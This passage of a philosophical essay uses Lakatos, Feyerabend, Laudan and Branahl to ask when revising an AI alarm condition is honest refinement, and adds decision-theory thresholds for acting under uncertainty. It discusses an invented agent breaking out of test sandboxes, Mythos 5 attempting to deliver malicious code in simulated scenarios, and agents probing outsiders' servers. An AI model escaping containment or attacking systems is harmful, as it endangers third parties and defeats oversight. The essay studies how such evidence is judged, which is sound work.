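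A stricter rule would have eliminated theories that turned out well. Newton's theory faced many contrary observations when it appeared, and his followers dealt with them one at a time, often by showing that the observations were wrong. A programme may also fall behind for reasons that have little to do with its core, such as needing an instrument, a piece of mathematics or an auxiliary theory that nobody has invented yet. For decades, the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of particles, trailed a rival that did not assume atoms. In 1905 it led to an explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and overtook its rival. Lakatos concluded that scientists should shelter a young programme "for a while" from a powerful competitor. He did not say how long, and Paul Feyerabend objected to the missing time limit.

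Lakatos called the belief that a rule of method can judge a theory at once "instant rationality." He attributed it to philosophers who wanted proof before publication, to those who hoped a machine could calculate how far the evidence supports a theory, and to those who expected one failed experiment to be enough to eliminate a theory. He replied that "rationality works much slower than most people tend to think, and, even then, fallibly." Bayesians such as Dorling are close to the second group. But Lakatos's criticism leaves room for calculations like the one about the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July 2026 incident, because that calculation concerned one excuse for one event, and Lakatos was writing about whole research programmes.

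### What readers can check, and when

Suppose the agent in the invented example breaks out in 20 of 50 test runs on 1 March, and the author announces the safety-test exception on 10 March.

Readers can check on 10 March whether the revision adds testable content. The exception by itself removes some. The original condition accompanied the claim that the agent attacks nobody, in safety tests or elsewhere, and the revised condition accompanies the narrower claim that it attacks nobody outside safety tests. Any result that refutes the narrower claim also refutes the original, but an attack during a safety test refutes only the original.

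The author can make up for this by explaining the break-outs in a way that leads to a new, testable prediction. Suppose the author says that the agent broke out because its task in the test was to hack, and predicts that on ordinary programming jobs it will break out in at most 1 of 50 runs, even if the network has the same gap and the answers the agent needs lie outside. The critics expect far more break-outs, because breaking out would help the agent finish those jobs. Readers can see on 10 March that the author's claim could fail, even if they don't know who is right.

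Readers can also check whether the revision belongs to a plan. Lakatos distinguished three faults that people call "ad hoc". An assumption may predict nothing new, its new predictions may all fail, or it may be a patch with no connection to the programme's plan. Readers can check for the first and third faults on the day of the revision. The March exception carries out a plan if the author wrote in January that results from tests that ask for hacking would count separately. If the author first thought of the distinction on 9 March, the exception is a patch, though it may still be a good one.

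A finding that the revision adds content is safer than a finding that it adds none. Lakatos first wrote that logical analysis instantly settles whether a revision adds content, but he partly took this back about forty pages later in the same essay. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom implied a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen that Johann Balmer had already published, so on this point the model seemed to predict nothing new. Once physicists trusted the model, they could read the formula as a new fact about the energies of electrons. Similarly, a revision that looks empty on 10 March may have consequences that nobody has noticed yet. A written prediction of at most 1 in 50, by contrast, keeps its content unless someone changes what counts as breaking out.

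The prediction can't be confirmed until the runs are done. Lakatos warned that confirmation may take "an indefinite time", but 50 runs might take a week if the developer still has the agent. Suppose the results arrive on 1 April and show that the agent broke out in 12 of the 50 runs, so the author's prediction has failed. By Lakatos's rule the programme is not yet degenerating, because he asked only for occasional success. The author may reply that the jobs were unrealistic and offer another prediction. On 1 April a reader can still say that the author made a risky prediction that failed, and that the series has no successes so far.

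Finding out whether a rival theory does better takes even longer. According to Lakatos, a theory counts as falsified only once a better one exists. The better theory has to explain what the old one explained, make additional predictions, and have some of those confirmed. The critics in the example would have to explain why the agent behaves well in most ordinary work and also predict trouble that the author does not expect. Checking this could take records from many months of use. The comparison can't start until the critics say what they expect.

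The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos wanted people to keep a bad programme until a better one came along, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without a replacement. This more relaxed reading suits alarm conditions, because people shouldn't need a complete theory of how AI agents behave before they stop relying on a reassuring one.

Lakatos's test never rules out the author's programme for good. Lakatos held that even after several defeats, a programme's supporters could revive it with a new version if observation confirmed that version's new content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we can say at most that a programme does not look healthy at present and that its prospects of recovery are poor. After five failed exceptions, the author's sixth may be right, although few people would expect it to be.

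Even a progressive series may not refine the condition, because refinement means making it a better sign of the danger. The author's predictions about programming jobs might all come true while the agent remained dangerous in some other kind of work. A condition can also be refined without predicting anything surprising, as when a town council finds its flood mark on a sinking post and repaints it at the proper height. Lakatos made a similar complaint about Karl Popper, whose ideas he built on, saying that Popper had given no reason to think that playing the game of science well leads to the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the complaint applies equally to Lakatos, who must also assume that programmes with surprising successes tend to be closer to the truth. For alarm conditions, this assumption is most plausible when the successful predictions are about the behaviour people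 fear.

### How long some verdicts took

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, which implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax, and Copernicus explained that the stars were too far away for it to show. His explanation was testable, since it implied that good enough instruments would find a very small shift. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured one, about as wide as a small coin seen from ten kilometres away.

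A successful search for stellar parallax would support Copernicus, but a failed one could never count against him, because he set no upper limit on the distance of the stars. The claim that bad behaviour in AI agents is "too rare to show up in tests" has the same problem unless its author also says how rare.

The perihelion of Mercury, the point where the planet comes closest to the sun, moves slowly round the sun. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it was moving about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He had earlier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its expected path, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that spot within a month. So Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter near the sun was disturbing Mercury. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they named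 Vulcan, and a few thought they had seen it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the motion without any such planet. In Lakatos's view, only a better theory could turn an old puzzle like this into a refutation of Newton.

Neptune and Vulcan show the limits of judging a revision when it is made. Le Verrier proposed both planets to reconcile Newtonian gravity with unexplained motions of known planets. Only Neptune turned out to exist, but a careful reader at the time would have rated both proposals equally testable, since he said roughly where to look for each planet. The Vulcan proposal even had the better track record behind it, because Le Verrier had already been right about Neptune.

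Lakatos also followed, from 1815 to 1911, the more complicated history of William Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole numbers. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples for chlorine's weight of about 35.5 and developed better ways to purify them. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had made very careful measurements, declared the hypothesis unfounded. The Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac replied at once that imperfect methods might still explain the differences from whole numbers. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. This was a good guess, but his specific theories about how to separate the components failed.

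After 1910 Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues worked out that atoms of one element can differ in weight yet behave identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, with weights close to 35 and 37. No chemical purification could have separated them, so Prout's supporters had spent most of a century improving the wrong methods. A reader who called the programme degenerating in 1887 would have had a strong case, but would have had to withdraw that judgment within a generation. The revived hypothesis differed from the original, since the separate forms have weights only close to whole numbers and chemists had to change what they meant by a pure element. Physicists also found ways to separate the two forms, without which this change would have been a mere redefinition.

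Even Lakatos, who had invented the test and had decades of hindsight, found the verdict on the neutrino unclear. In 1914 James Chadwick found that electrons from a type of radioactive decay come out with a continuous range of energies, and it later appeared that some energy was going missing. Bohr was willing to give up the law of conservation of energy in such decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was carrying the energy away. Although his proposal sounds like a textbook excuse, it also implied that the energies of the electrons must have a sharp upper limit, and by 1934 experiments supported this. Paul Dirac still made fun of the proposal in 1936. Physicists first detected the particle in 1956. Yet in Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos said it was doubtful whether neutrino research had been progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950, and that the verdict after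 1950 was still not clear.

In all these cases, somebody applied the labels after the event, but Peter Urbach applied them to a dispute that was still going on. In 1974, with Lakatos's active encouragement, he examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. He concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large differences in scores between generations. Heredity could not explain the gap, because the higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this put the supposedly degenerate programme in the lead, and it calls Urbach's paper something of an own goal for Lakatos's method. Urbach could still have been right about which programme had the better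 record by 1974, but anyone who had used his verdict to decide which programme to believe would have been misled.

The ARC-AGI reasoning tests give a rough idea of how fast AI systems change by comparison. *Summits and Goalposts* reports that leading models improved over five years on the first version, then took only about a year to approach human scores on the second.

| Case | Start | End | Time between |
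|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar parallax | 1543, Copernicus's theory | 1838, first measurement | 295 years |
| Prout's hypothesis | 1815, first published | About 1911, explanation of chlorine's weight | About 96 years |
| Perihelion of Mercury | 1859, Le Verrier's report | 1915, Einstein's explanation | 56 years |
| Neutrino | 1930, Pauli's proposal | 1956, first detection | 26 years |
| Environmentalist programme on IQ | 1974, Urbach's verdict | 1987, Flynn's findings | 13 years |
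| *ARC-AGI-1, for comparison* | 2019, models at about 5% | Late 2024, about 80% | About 5 years |
| *ARC-AGI-2, for comparison* | Early 2025, release | About a year later, near human scores | About 1 year |

Even in the 13 years between Urbach and Flynn, about a dozen tests like ARC-AGI-2 could appear and become obsolete at the recent pace. The comparison is crude because one family of puzzles covers a small part of what AI systems do.

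The historical delays don't carry over directly to AI. Astronomers had to wait for better telescopes and could not rerun Mercury's orbit under different conditions, but testers can run an agent 50 times in a week. However, AI develops so quickly that developers may replace a system before anyone has reached a verdict on it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, for example, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in most runs and its successor hardly ever did, so even a well-founded verdict on Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to its successor.

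### What hand-picked histories cannot show

Philosophers discuss these cases because the delay was long or the ending surprising, so they don't show how long a verdict usually takes or how often a lagging programme recovers. The prediction of Neptune was confirmed in less than a month. The Vulcan hypothesis never recovered, and neither did René Descartes's theory that whirlpools of invisible fluid carry the planets round the sun, although his followers defended it for a long time.

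Lakatos also had a reason to prefer stories in which persistence paid off. In a 1971 paper, *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, he proposed judging theories of scientific method by how much of the history of great science they make look rational. But scientists' work is usually called great because it succeeded. A sample of great science will therefore include many people who ignored contrary evidence and were right, but few who ignored it and were wrong. Such a sample can show that stubbornness is sometimes justified, but not how far to trust a stubborn person whose case is still undecided.

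Lakatos also rewrote some of the history. In his 1968 paper, he said Prout knew very well about the results that did not fit and blamed them on impure samples. He repeated this in 1970 but added a footnote admitting that it was a "rational reconstruction" and that the real Prout had denied there were any such results, claiming that chlorine's weight was exactly 36. The dates of the later disputes are still accurate, but Lakatos partly invented the foresight that made Prout's programme look so well planned from the start. Lakatos was open about this habit and joked that actual history is often a caricature of its rational reconstructions. Critics answered that he was making up examples to suit his philosophy.

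The lengths in the table also depend on which events mark the start and end of each lag. Most astronomers had accepted that the earth moves long before 1838. In the 1720s, while looking for parallax, James Bradley found a different yearly shift in the positions of stars, which also comes from the earth's motion. If that counts as the confirmation, the lag falls from 295 years to about 185. For Mercury, one could start counting in 1859, with the anomaly, or stop early, when most astronomers had given up looking for Vulcan. The cases still show that well-informed people can reach a reasonable verdict and see it overturned decades later, since a single clear case is enough to establish that.

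### Using the labels at once in 2026

Some writers on AI now use Lakatos's labels without waiting for hindsight. *Summits and Goalposts* likens the ARC-AGI series to a progressive programme. It compares the makers of the tests to the astronomers who predicted Neptune's position, and people who keep finding new reasons why AI isn't intelligent to the ancient astronomers who kept adding circles to their model of the heavens. The series starts from François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The second version tests, among other things, whether a model can combine several rules. The third, released in March 2026, is interactive and requires exploration, goal-setting and planning. Soon after its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

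The essay was right to say that the new version adds testable content, because the test's makers named the skills they thought models lacked and built a test that a model could pass. The low scores also give some confirmation, because they show that models can do well on the second version and still fail the third. But predicting low scores was not very risky, since test designers who know what current models do badly can usually produce something those models will fail. It would be riskier to predict that models with low scores will also struggle with unfamiliar work outside the test, and scores from the first weeks can't settle that.

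The essay also could not claim that the programme had beaten its rivals. One rival view is that developers will close each gap with further training. Models took a year to catch up on the second version, which fits this view at least as well as it fits the programme. In fairness, the essay says only that the series is "like" a progressive programme, and its author had a real series to examine, with three versions over seven years.

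The essay's claims about the other side need the same care. If a commentator responds to a new result by saying "that isn't real understanding" and names no task that would show real understanding, readers can say immediately that the response adds no testable content. They need a longer record before they can call the commentator's position degenerating. Many commentators have published their reasons for years and so have such a record, but the judgment then has to rest on all of those reasons, not just the latest.

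The labels fit definitions less well because a definition predicts nothing by itself. Dropping or changing one is neither progressive nor degenerating until somebody uses it to make a claim. The essay also discusses Helen Toner, who argued that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was a useful term around 2006, when it marked a contrast with systems that did a single task. She finds it less useful now that the best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Some critics go further and treat the changing definitions as proof that the pursuit of AGI is a degenerating programme. The changes alone don't prove this. But if a company has promised AGI by a certain year and then redefines the term so that a system it already sells qualifies, readers can see at once that the promise now rules out less, and they can object on that ground alone.

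To show that the whole pursuit is degenerating, the critics would also need a run of failed predictions and a rival with a better record. Such a record can change quickly. In early 2025, someone could cite models' failures on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation of a permanent limit, but about a year later models came close to human scores.

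## Feyerabend's objection and the replies to it

Lakatos asked people to be patient with a programme that is doing badly, but he never said for how long. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and close friend, thought this ruined the theory. Any time limit would sometimes make people drop a programme that was about to recover, but without a limit, Lakatos's test would never require them to drop one. People who rely on an alarm condition have the same problem when its author, after four failed exceptions, asks them to accept a fifth.

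### The missing time limit

Feyerabend made the argument in "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in the 1970 volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited. Lakatos had criticized other philosophers for rejecting theories too quickly, and Feyerabend asked how much time was enough. A standard applied only after waiting has no practical force without a time limit, since an apparent decline may be the beginning of a long advance. But Lakatos's own criticism applies to any limit: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos was keeping his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

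Feyerabend returned to the argument in *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as a "Fellow-Anarchist". *Feyerabend 16* (2018), a commentary that reprints much of the relevant chapter, includes his comparison of a failing programme to a caterpillar, which reaches its lowest state just as the butterfly is about to emerge. He wrote that scientists may leave such a programme or equally well stay with it. Because Lakatos's standards allow both, nobody can use them to show that either choice is unreasonable. Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" makes a similar point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he meant any stricter rule would exclude some of what people already regard as the best science. His main example was Galileo, who used some dubious rhetoric to support his case.

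Programmes and ideas sometimes recover. Astronomers had long given up the ancient idea of a moving earth when Copernicus revived it. The environmentalist programme on IQ also recovered after Urbach had judged it degenerating.

Feyerabend's examples show that some programmes recover, but not how many. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 programmes have each failed five times in a row and that 10 of them will recover. People who drop every programme after five failures will be right 90 times and wrong 10 times. Whether that is a good rule depends on how many programmes recover and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Too much patience does fairly little harm in astronomy, where a few people may waste their careers. It can do far more when the failing programme is the main reason for believing that an AI agent is safe.

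Motterlini (2013), in *For and Against Method*, presents the dispute as an invented dialogue between Lakatos and Feyerabend, with footnotes to what they and others wrote. His Lakatos says that in the history of physics, nobody who stuck to a badly degenerating programme when a progressive one was available has ever turned it round. He adds that general ideas such as atomism did come back, but as parts of new programmes. This is a useful reply to someone who treats every recovery as equally likely, but it depends on how bad a programme's record must be to count as badly degenerating. Someone defending the claim can nearly always say that a programme which recovered had not been degenerating so badly.

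The question "why not wait a little longer?" is also an objection only to exact limits, since one more attempt seldom makes much difference. People can be unsure whether to give up after three failed exceptions or six and still be sure that fifty is too many. Lakatos preferred to let a rival's success decide when to abandon a programme, but this doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, because a programme that has fallen behind may overtake its rival later.

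### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos's usual reply was that a methodology is for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists. In Motterlini's reconstruction, Lakatos can explain why it is rational to accept Einstein's theory rather than Newton's without telling any physicist which of the two to work on. The career of the French physicist Augustin Fresnel shows why Lakatos wanted to leave scientists this freedom. When Fresnel took up the wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, it was not clearly the best theory available, and his own work made it the best. If scientists had to work on whichever theory had the most support, Fresnel could not have worked on the wave theory.

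Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor public record. He thought that taking this risk can be perfectly rational, but that pretending it doesn't exist is irrational and dishonest.

An author can meet this condition on the day of a revision. In the invented example, an honest record on 1 April would contain the original alarm condition, the safety-test exception, the author's prediction and both sets of test results. An author who publishes only the current wording breaks Lakatos's rule, even if that wording is a refinement. Publishing the full record satisfies the rule even when the author is moving the goalposts, so compliance shows candour but shows little about whether the revision is sound. The rule is still useful because other people need the record to judge the revision.

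Feyerabend answered that on this view a thief may steal as much as he likes and still be praised by everyone as an honest man, as long as he admits to stealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his point with a police force that may describe people as criminals but may never arrest them. An author could likewise admit that six exceptions had failed and then announce a seventh.

Lakatos did want a bad record to have consequences. He said that editors should refuse to publish papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he wrote that scientists must keep the "determination to eliminate" some programmes under objectively defined conditions. He also hoped that his methodology would help in devising laws against the "intellectual pollution" he saw in much of social psychology. Feyerabend replied that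 Lakatos was trying to have it both ways. If editors and funders shut a programme down, its supporters can't carry on and recover, even if the methodologist declines to give advice. Feyerabend was right about this. Lakatos had left the decision to editors and funders, who would still need to know how long to wait.

Lakatos died in February 1974 without writing his promised reply to *Against Method*. He had been reading drafts of Feyerabend's argument for about six years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his surviving letters contain cheerful threats to demolish it but no worked-out answer.

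Appraisal without advice may suit physics, but it doesn't suit a warning, because a warning is itself advice. The painted flood mark is useful because the town council has promised to tell people to leave when the water reaches it. Suppose the council instead announced the height of the river and admitted that its recent forecasts had been poor, but declined to say whether anyone should leave. It would have fully followed Lakatos's rule, but the people by the river would be no better off.

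His rule also suits people who risk mainly their own time. The chemists who spent decades purifying chlorine to defend Prout's hypothesis lost that time, but nobody else lost much. When a developer openly admits that its reassuring hypothesis has a bad record and keeps relying on it, much of the risk falls on outsiders, such as the owners of systems that an escaped agent might attack. By admitting the bad record, the developer lets those people see the risk but doesn't give them a way to refuse it.

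### Advice to a community

Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos and his co-editor in 1970, tried to rescue the methodology in *Method or Madness?* (1976). He suggested that it could guide the scientific community even if it could not guide individual scientists. A community can put most of its people and money into the programme with the better record and leave a few people working on the other, so that somebody will notice if the weaker programme recovers. The advice also rules out putting all the money into the programme with the worse record.

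Basing this advice on a programme's good record requires assuming that past success is some evidence about the programme's future. Lakatos had asked Popper to admit a similar assumption. The Lakatos of Motterlini's dialogue makes it too, and adds that "most" of the community's resources does not mean all of them. According to Motterlini's notes, this part of the dialogue comes from Lakatos and his colleague John Worrall, both of whom officially denied that a methodology should give practising scientists advice.

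Musgrave set out his case as a deductive argument, and in *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978) a critic objected to each of its premises. But the critic did not think Lakatos and Worrall were right to reject advice, and said that a successful attack on Musgrave would be a Pyrrhic victory. The critic therefore wanted a better argument for Musgrave's conclusion.

Musgrave co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Lakatos, which mentions his attempt to answer Feyerabend's dilemma in a 1976 chapter. The article, as revised in June 2026, concludes that answering the dilemma is still "very much, an open problem" for the methodology of research programmes, even though Musgrave had every reason to judge his own solution kindly.

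For alarm conditions, advice to a community works well for dividing up research. Suppose a government funds ten teams to study why agents break out. After the results of 1 April, it might ask seven to work on the critics' explanation and leave three on the author's. If the author turns out to be right, three teams will be able to show it.

The advice to put most, though not all, resources into the better programme is sensible for deciding what to study, but dangerous as a rule for deciding what to rely on for safety. A developer either continues a training run or stops it, and can't divide the run between two views according to how well each is supported. In science, a minority that clings to a failing programme does little harm and may do some good, but a single AI company that keeps relying on a discredited reassurance may cause the accident that all the others took care to avoid.

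The scientific community also has editors and funders who can be independent of the programmes they judge. When a company writes an alarm condition, runs the tests and pays for the research, there may be no independent community able to follow the advice.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Larry Laudan offered a different repair in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to find out what it can do. He argued that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems and left the fewest difficulties, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. John Dalton's early atomic theory was in this position. It explained far less than the established chemistry, but it was already giving striking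 results about the proportions in which substances combine.

Lakatos had come close to this distinction when he said that a physicist could accept Einstein's theory and still work on Newton's. Laudan added a standard for choosing what to work on. On his view, a programme is worth pursuing only if it is making some progress now, and the mere possibility that it will recover is not enough.

This considerably weakens Feyerabend's dilemma. His warning about dropping a programme too early is alarming because he takes dropping it to mean ending work on it. If people only stop accepting the programme, its supporters can keep working on it, and everyone else can accept it again if it recovers. A smaller version of the time-limit problem remains, because someone has to choose the period over which to measure the rate of progress. A programme with one success in the past year and none in the nine years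 before looks quick when measured over one year and slow when measured over ten.

In the invented example, readers on 1 April don't have to accept the critics' view, which has a short record and doesn't yet explain the agent's usual good behaviour. But the critics' view fits the results on ordinary jobs better than the author's view does, and that is enough to make it worth pursuing, for instance by giving the same jobs to other agents.

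Laudan was writing about research, but people also take protective measures without accepting that the harm will occur. They insure their houses, for example, without believing there will be a fire. A developer therefore can't excuse inaction by pointing out that experts still disagree.

The distinction between pursuing and accepting a hypothesis can be misused in two ways. One is to act on every idea that deserves study. Almost any hypothesis with a recent success is worth a week's work, but if a town evacuated on such grounds, some residents would soon ignore the orders. Evidence that justifies pursuing a hypothesis may therefore be too weak to justify an expensive measure, although such a measure does not require evidence strong enough for acceptance. The other misuse is for a developer to announce that it is taking an alarm seriously, commission a study, and carry on as before. The developer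 is pursuing the alarming hypothesis in Laudan's sense, but nobody is safer until the study changes what the developer does.

People can also pursue a revision without accepting it. In March the author could have kept the original alarm condition in force while investigating whether safety tests provoke break-outs that would not happen elsewhere. If the evidence supported the revision, the author could then have adopted it. This approach would separate honest curiosity about a faulty test from the wish to be rid of its result, but it works only if somebody can carry out the investigation.

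### When the evidence is blocked from outside

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a research programme is progressive or degenerating. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that neither of Lakatos's labels fits a programme that has no evidence either way because the necessary experiments are out of reach. Some theories in particle physics concern energies about a hundred billion times higher than today's colliders can produce. The proposed next collider would reach roughly ten times today's energies, in some forty years. Physicists may already have written down the correct theory and have no way to find out. Their programme hasn't had the successes that would make it progressive, but calling it degenerating would blame the theory for the limits of the colliders.

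Branahl proposes to call such a programme "stagnant", by which he means that nobody can at present judge whether it is promising. It must meet four criteria:

1. Researchers in the field no longer think it appropriate to call the programme progressive, because confirmation is overdue.
2. No rival programme is making progress that would show this one to be falling behind.
3. The obstacle lies outside the programme, in the limits of technology, money or human intellect. Wrong predictions, bad methods and badly posed problems don't count, and neither does having nothing left to discover.
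4. The questions are important enough to justify continued work, as funding and a supply of new researchers may indicate.

Branahl does not give a number of years for the first criterion. He says that most disciplines have a rough sense of how long is too long, and he concedes that "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins." His proposal leaves the time limit as vague as before, but under it people who want to wait can no longer just say that the programme may recover. They have to name an obstacle and show that it isn't of their own making.

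A few alarm conditions may deserve this treatment, such as Karnofsky's weapons example, for which nobody can run the ideal test. Branahl's obstacles are practical, but a moral or legal barrier seems just as external. If an author revises such a condition, critics can't fairly hold the lack of a decisive test against the revision, but they can still ask how the revised condition does on the safer tests that developers use instead.

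More often, somebody could run the test but nobody has. Suppose the developer in the invented example had never tried the agent on the 50 ordinary jobs. The author might then say that there is not enough evidence yet and that a fair-minded reader should withhold judgment. The claim that the agent would stay inside is untested, but it compares badly with Branahl's physics.

| Criterion | Particles far beyond the reach of colliders | The untested claim about the agent |
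|---|---|---|
| Confirmation is overdue | Decades without a confirmed prediction | Overdue within weeks, if anyone is keeping count |
| No rival is making progress | Theorists mostly share one core | The critics have a rival view and expect break-outs |
| The obstacle is external | No machine can produce the energies | The developer could run the jobs in a week |
| The work is worth continuing | Thousands of physicists work on it | AI attracts large budgets whatever the merits of this claim |

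Branahl thinks his sharp definition will stop scientists from using the label to keep a degenerating programme alive. But a developer with a stake in the outcome can meet some of the criteria more easily than he suggests. The first depends on people in the field admitting that confirmation is late, and the people who know most about an AI system often work for the company that built it. The fourth is easy to meet in any industry with plenty of money.

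The external obstacle criterion does the most to prevent abuse, but Branahl weakens it by counting a shortage of money as an obstacle. This is reasonable in particle physics, where physicists can't approve the funding for a collider themselves. But a developer that says a test is too expensive is usually talking about its own budget, and it may have spent far more on training the model than the test would cost. Outsiders can sometimes show that a test is feasible by running it, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its Mythos 5 replay.

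Branahl's advice about stagnant programmes has its own risk. He wants researchers to carry on with them, or at least to pause without shame. But in a footnote about the next collider, which he expects to cost 20 billion dollars, he suggests that governments might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of new life. It shows few signs because the experiments are so hard to do, so the wait could go on indefinitely unless cheaper evidence turns up elsewhere. A developer would be following the same policy if it put off expensive safety tests until signs of danger appeared, even though the tests are meant to find those signs.

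Physicists can also leave a question open for decades because little else depends on the answer. But when someone revises an alarm condition, either the old condition or the new one has to apply while people wait for a verdict, even if they have agreed on a date to revisit the question. If the new condition applies until somebody refutes it, withholding the verdict gives the revision's author everything a favourable verdict would, and also a reason not to run the test.

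## Why a warning cannot wait for hindsight

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can help people choose between the old alarm condition and the new one before they know whether the danger is real. The choice depends on how probable the danger is and how bad each mistake would be. When missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm, people should act at a probability well below the one at which they would call the question settled.

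### The probability at which to act

An author can raise the alarm when there is no danger, which costs F, such as the price of a needless pause in training. Or the author can stay silent when the danger is real, which costs M, the harm that the alarm would have prevented. If p is the probability of danger, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is cheaper when:

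> p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, the probability threshold for raising an alarm is 50%. If a missed alarm is 10 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%, and if it is 100 times as bad, to about 1%. Meteorologists use the same reasoning to advise fruit growers when to pay for protecting an orchard against frost.

At M = 100F, someone who is 95% sure there is no danger should still want the alarm, because the remaining 5% chance of danger is five times the threshold. In the invented example, the author would have to be about 99% sure the agent is safe before using the safety-test exception to cancel the alarm. Few of the disputes Lakatos studied reached that level of certainty within a decade.

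In the formula, p is the probability of danger, not the probability that the revision is goalpost moving. Even if the safety-test exception is a real refinement, other evidence could still leave a 3% chance of danger, which is enough to act on at these costs.

The formula can mislead in several ways. M covers only the harm that the measure would prevent, so if a pause would prevent only a tenth of the harm, M drops from 100F to 10F and the threshold rises to 9%. People can also inflate M. Anyone who sets it at a million times F must act on a one-in-a-million chance, which could justify an alarm about almost anything, including the danger that the protective measure itself leads to disaster. And if people raise alarms at exactly the 1% threshold, 99 out of 100 will be false. Listeners who expect alarms to be right most of the time will stop responding, and that loss of trust belongs in F.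 If it made F five times as large, the threshold would rise to about 5%.

### What a wait costs

An author who revises a condition seldom proposes to ignore the danger for good. The usual proposal is to wait for better evidence. The verdict lag is the time between a revision and the evidence that allows a well-founded verdict on it. Suppose that the danger is real and that the harm has a 1% chance of occurring in each month. The chance that it occurs during a 24-month lag is:

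> 1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21

So in about one case in five, the harm comes before the verdict does.

Waiting may also spare the author a needless alarm if it brings a reliable verdict. Suppose a correct verdict is certain to arrive at the end of the wait. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × M × the chance that the harm comes before the verdict, while acting now still has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. If M is 100F and the monthly risk is the same, waiting has the lower expected loss as long as p is below the figure in the last column.

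| Length of the wait | Chance that the harm comes first, if the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2% | 81% |
| 3 months | 3% | 25% |
| 1 year | 11% | 8% |
| 2 years | 21% | 4.5% |
| 13 years | 79% | 1.2% |

A developer that can run 50 ordinary jobs in a week may reasonably wait for the results, even if it thinks danger is more likely than not. But it took thirteen years for Flynn's findings to overturn Urbach's verdict on the IQ programmes, and waiting that long to act is almost no better than never acting. Feyerabend's question, "why not wait a little longer?", is easier to answer once we account for the harm each extra month of delay could do.

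These figures hold only if somebody runs the test. If nobody does, waiting produces no verdict and the threshold returns to 1%. The figures also depend on the monthly risk being constant, but nobody knows the monthly risk for AI, and it may grow as systems become more capable. The table compares waiting only with a full alarm. If the developer could pause for the three months at a tenth of the cost of a full alarm, pausing would be worthwhile once p passed about 3%.

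### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot just report whether a claim is true and leave managers and politicians to weigh the consequences of a mistake. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should demand much more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

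Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure. Even so, Jeffrey's proposal works fairly well for the last step of a safety assessment. A testing body can publish its estimate of p, and a regulator with different views about F and M can apply its own threshold.

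It works less well for the steps before anyone calculates a probability, as the philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes needless regulation more likely, while not counting it makes harm to the public more likely. Such choices shape the data later used to calculate the probability.

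People who read the logs of an AI agent make the same kind of choice. Anyone counting unauthorised actions, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its July 2026 tests, must decide how to count an agent that probed a stranger's server and then stopped. Two honest readers may disagree about whether a narrower definition of "attacked" is a refinement, because they fear different mistakes. The consequences of error can affect how much evidence someone should demand, but they are not evidence about what the agent did. Douglas did not mean that people may believe whatever is safest or most convenient.

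### Adding up weak evidence

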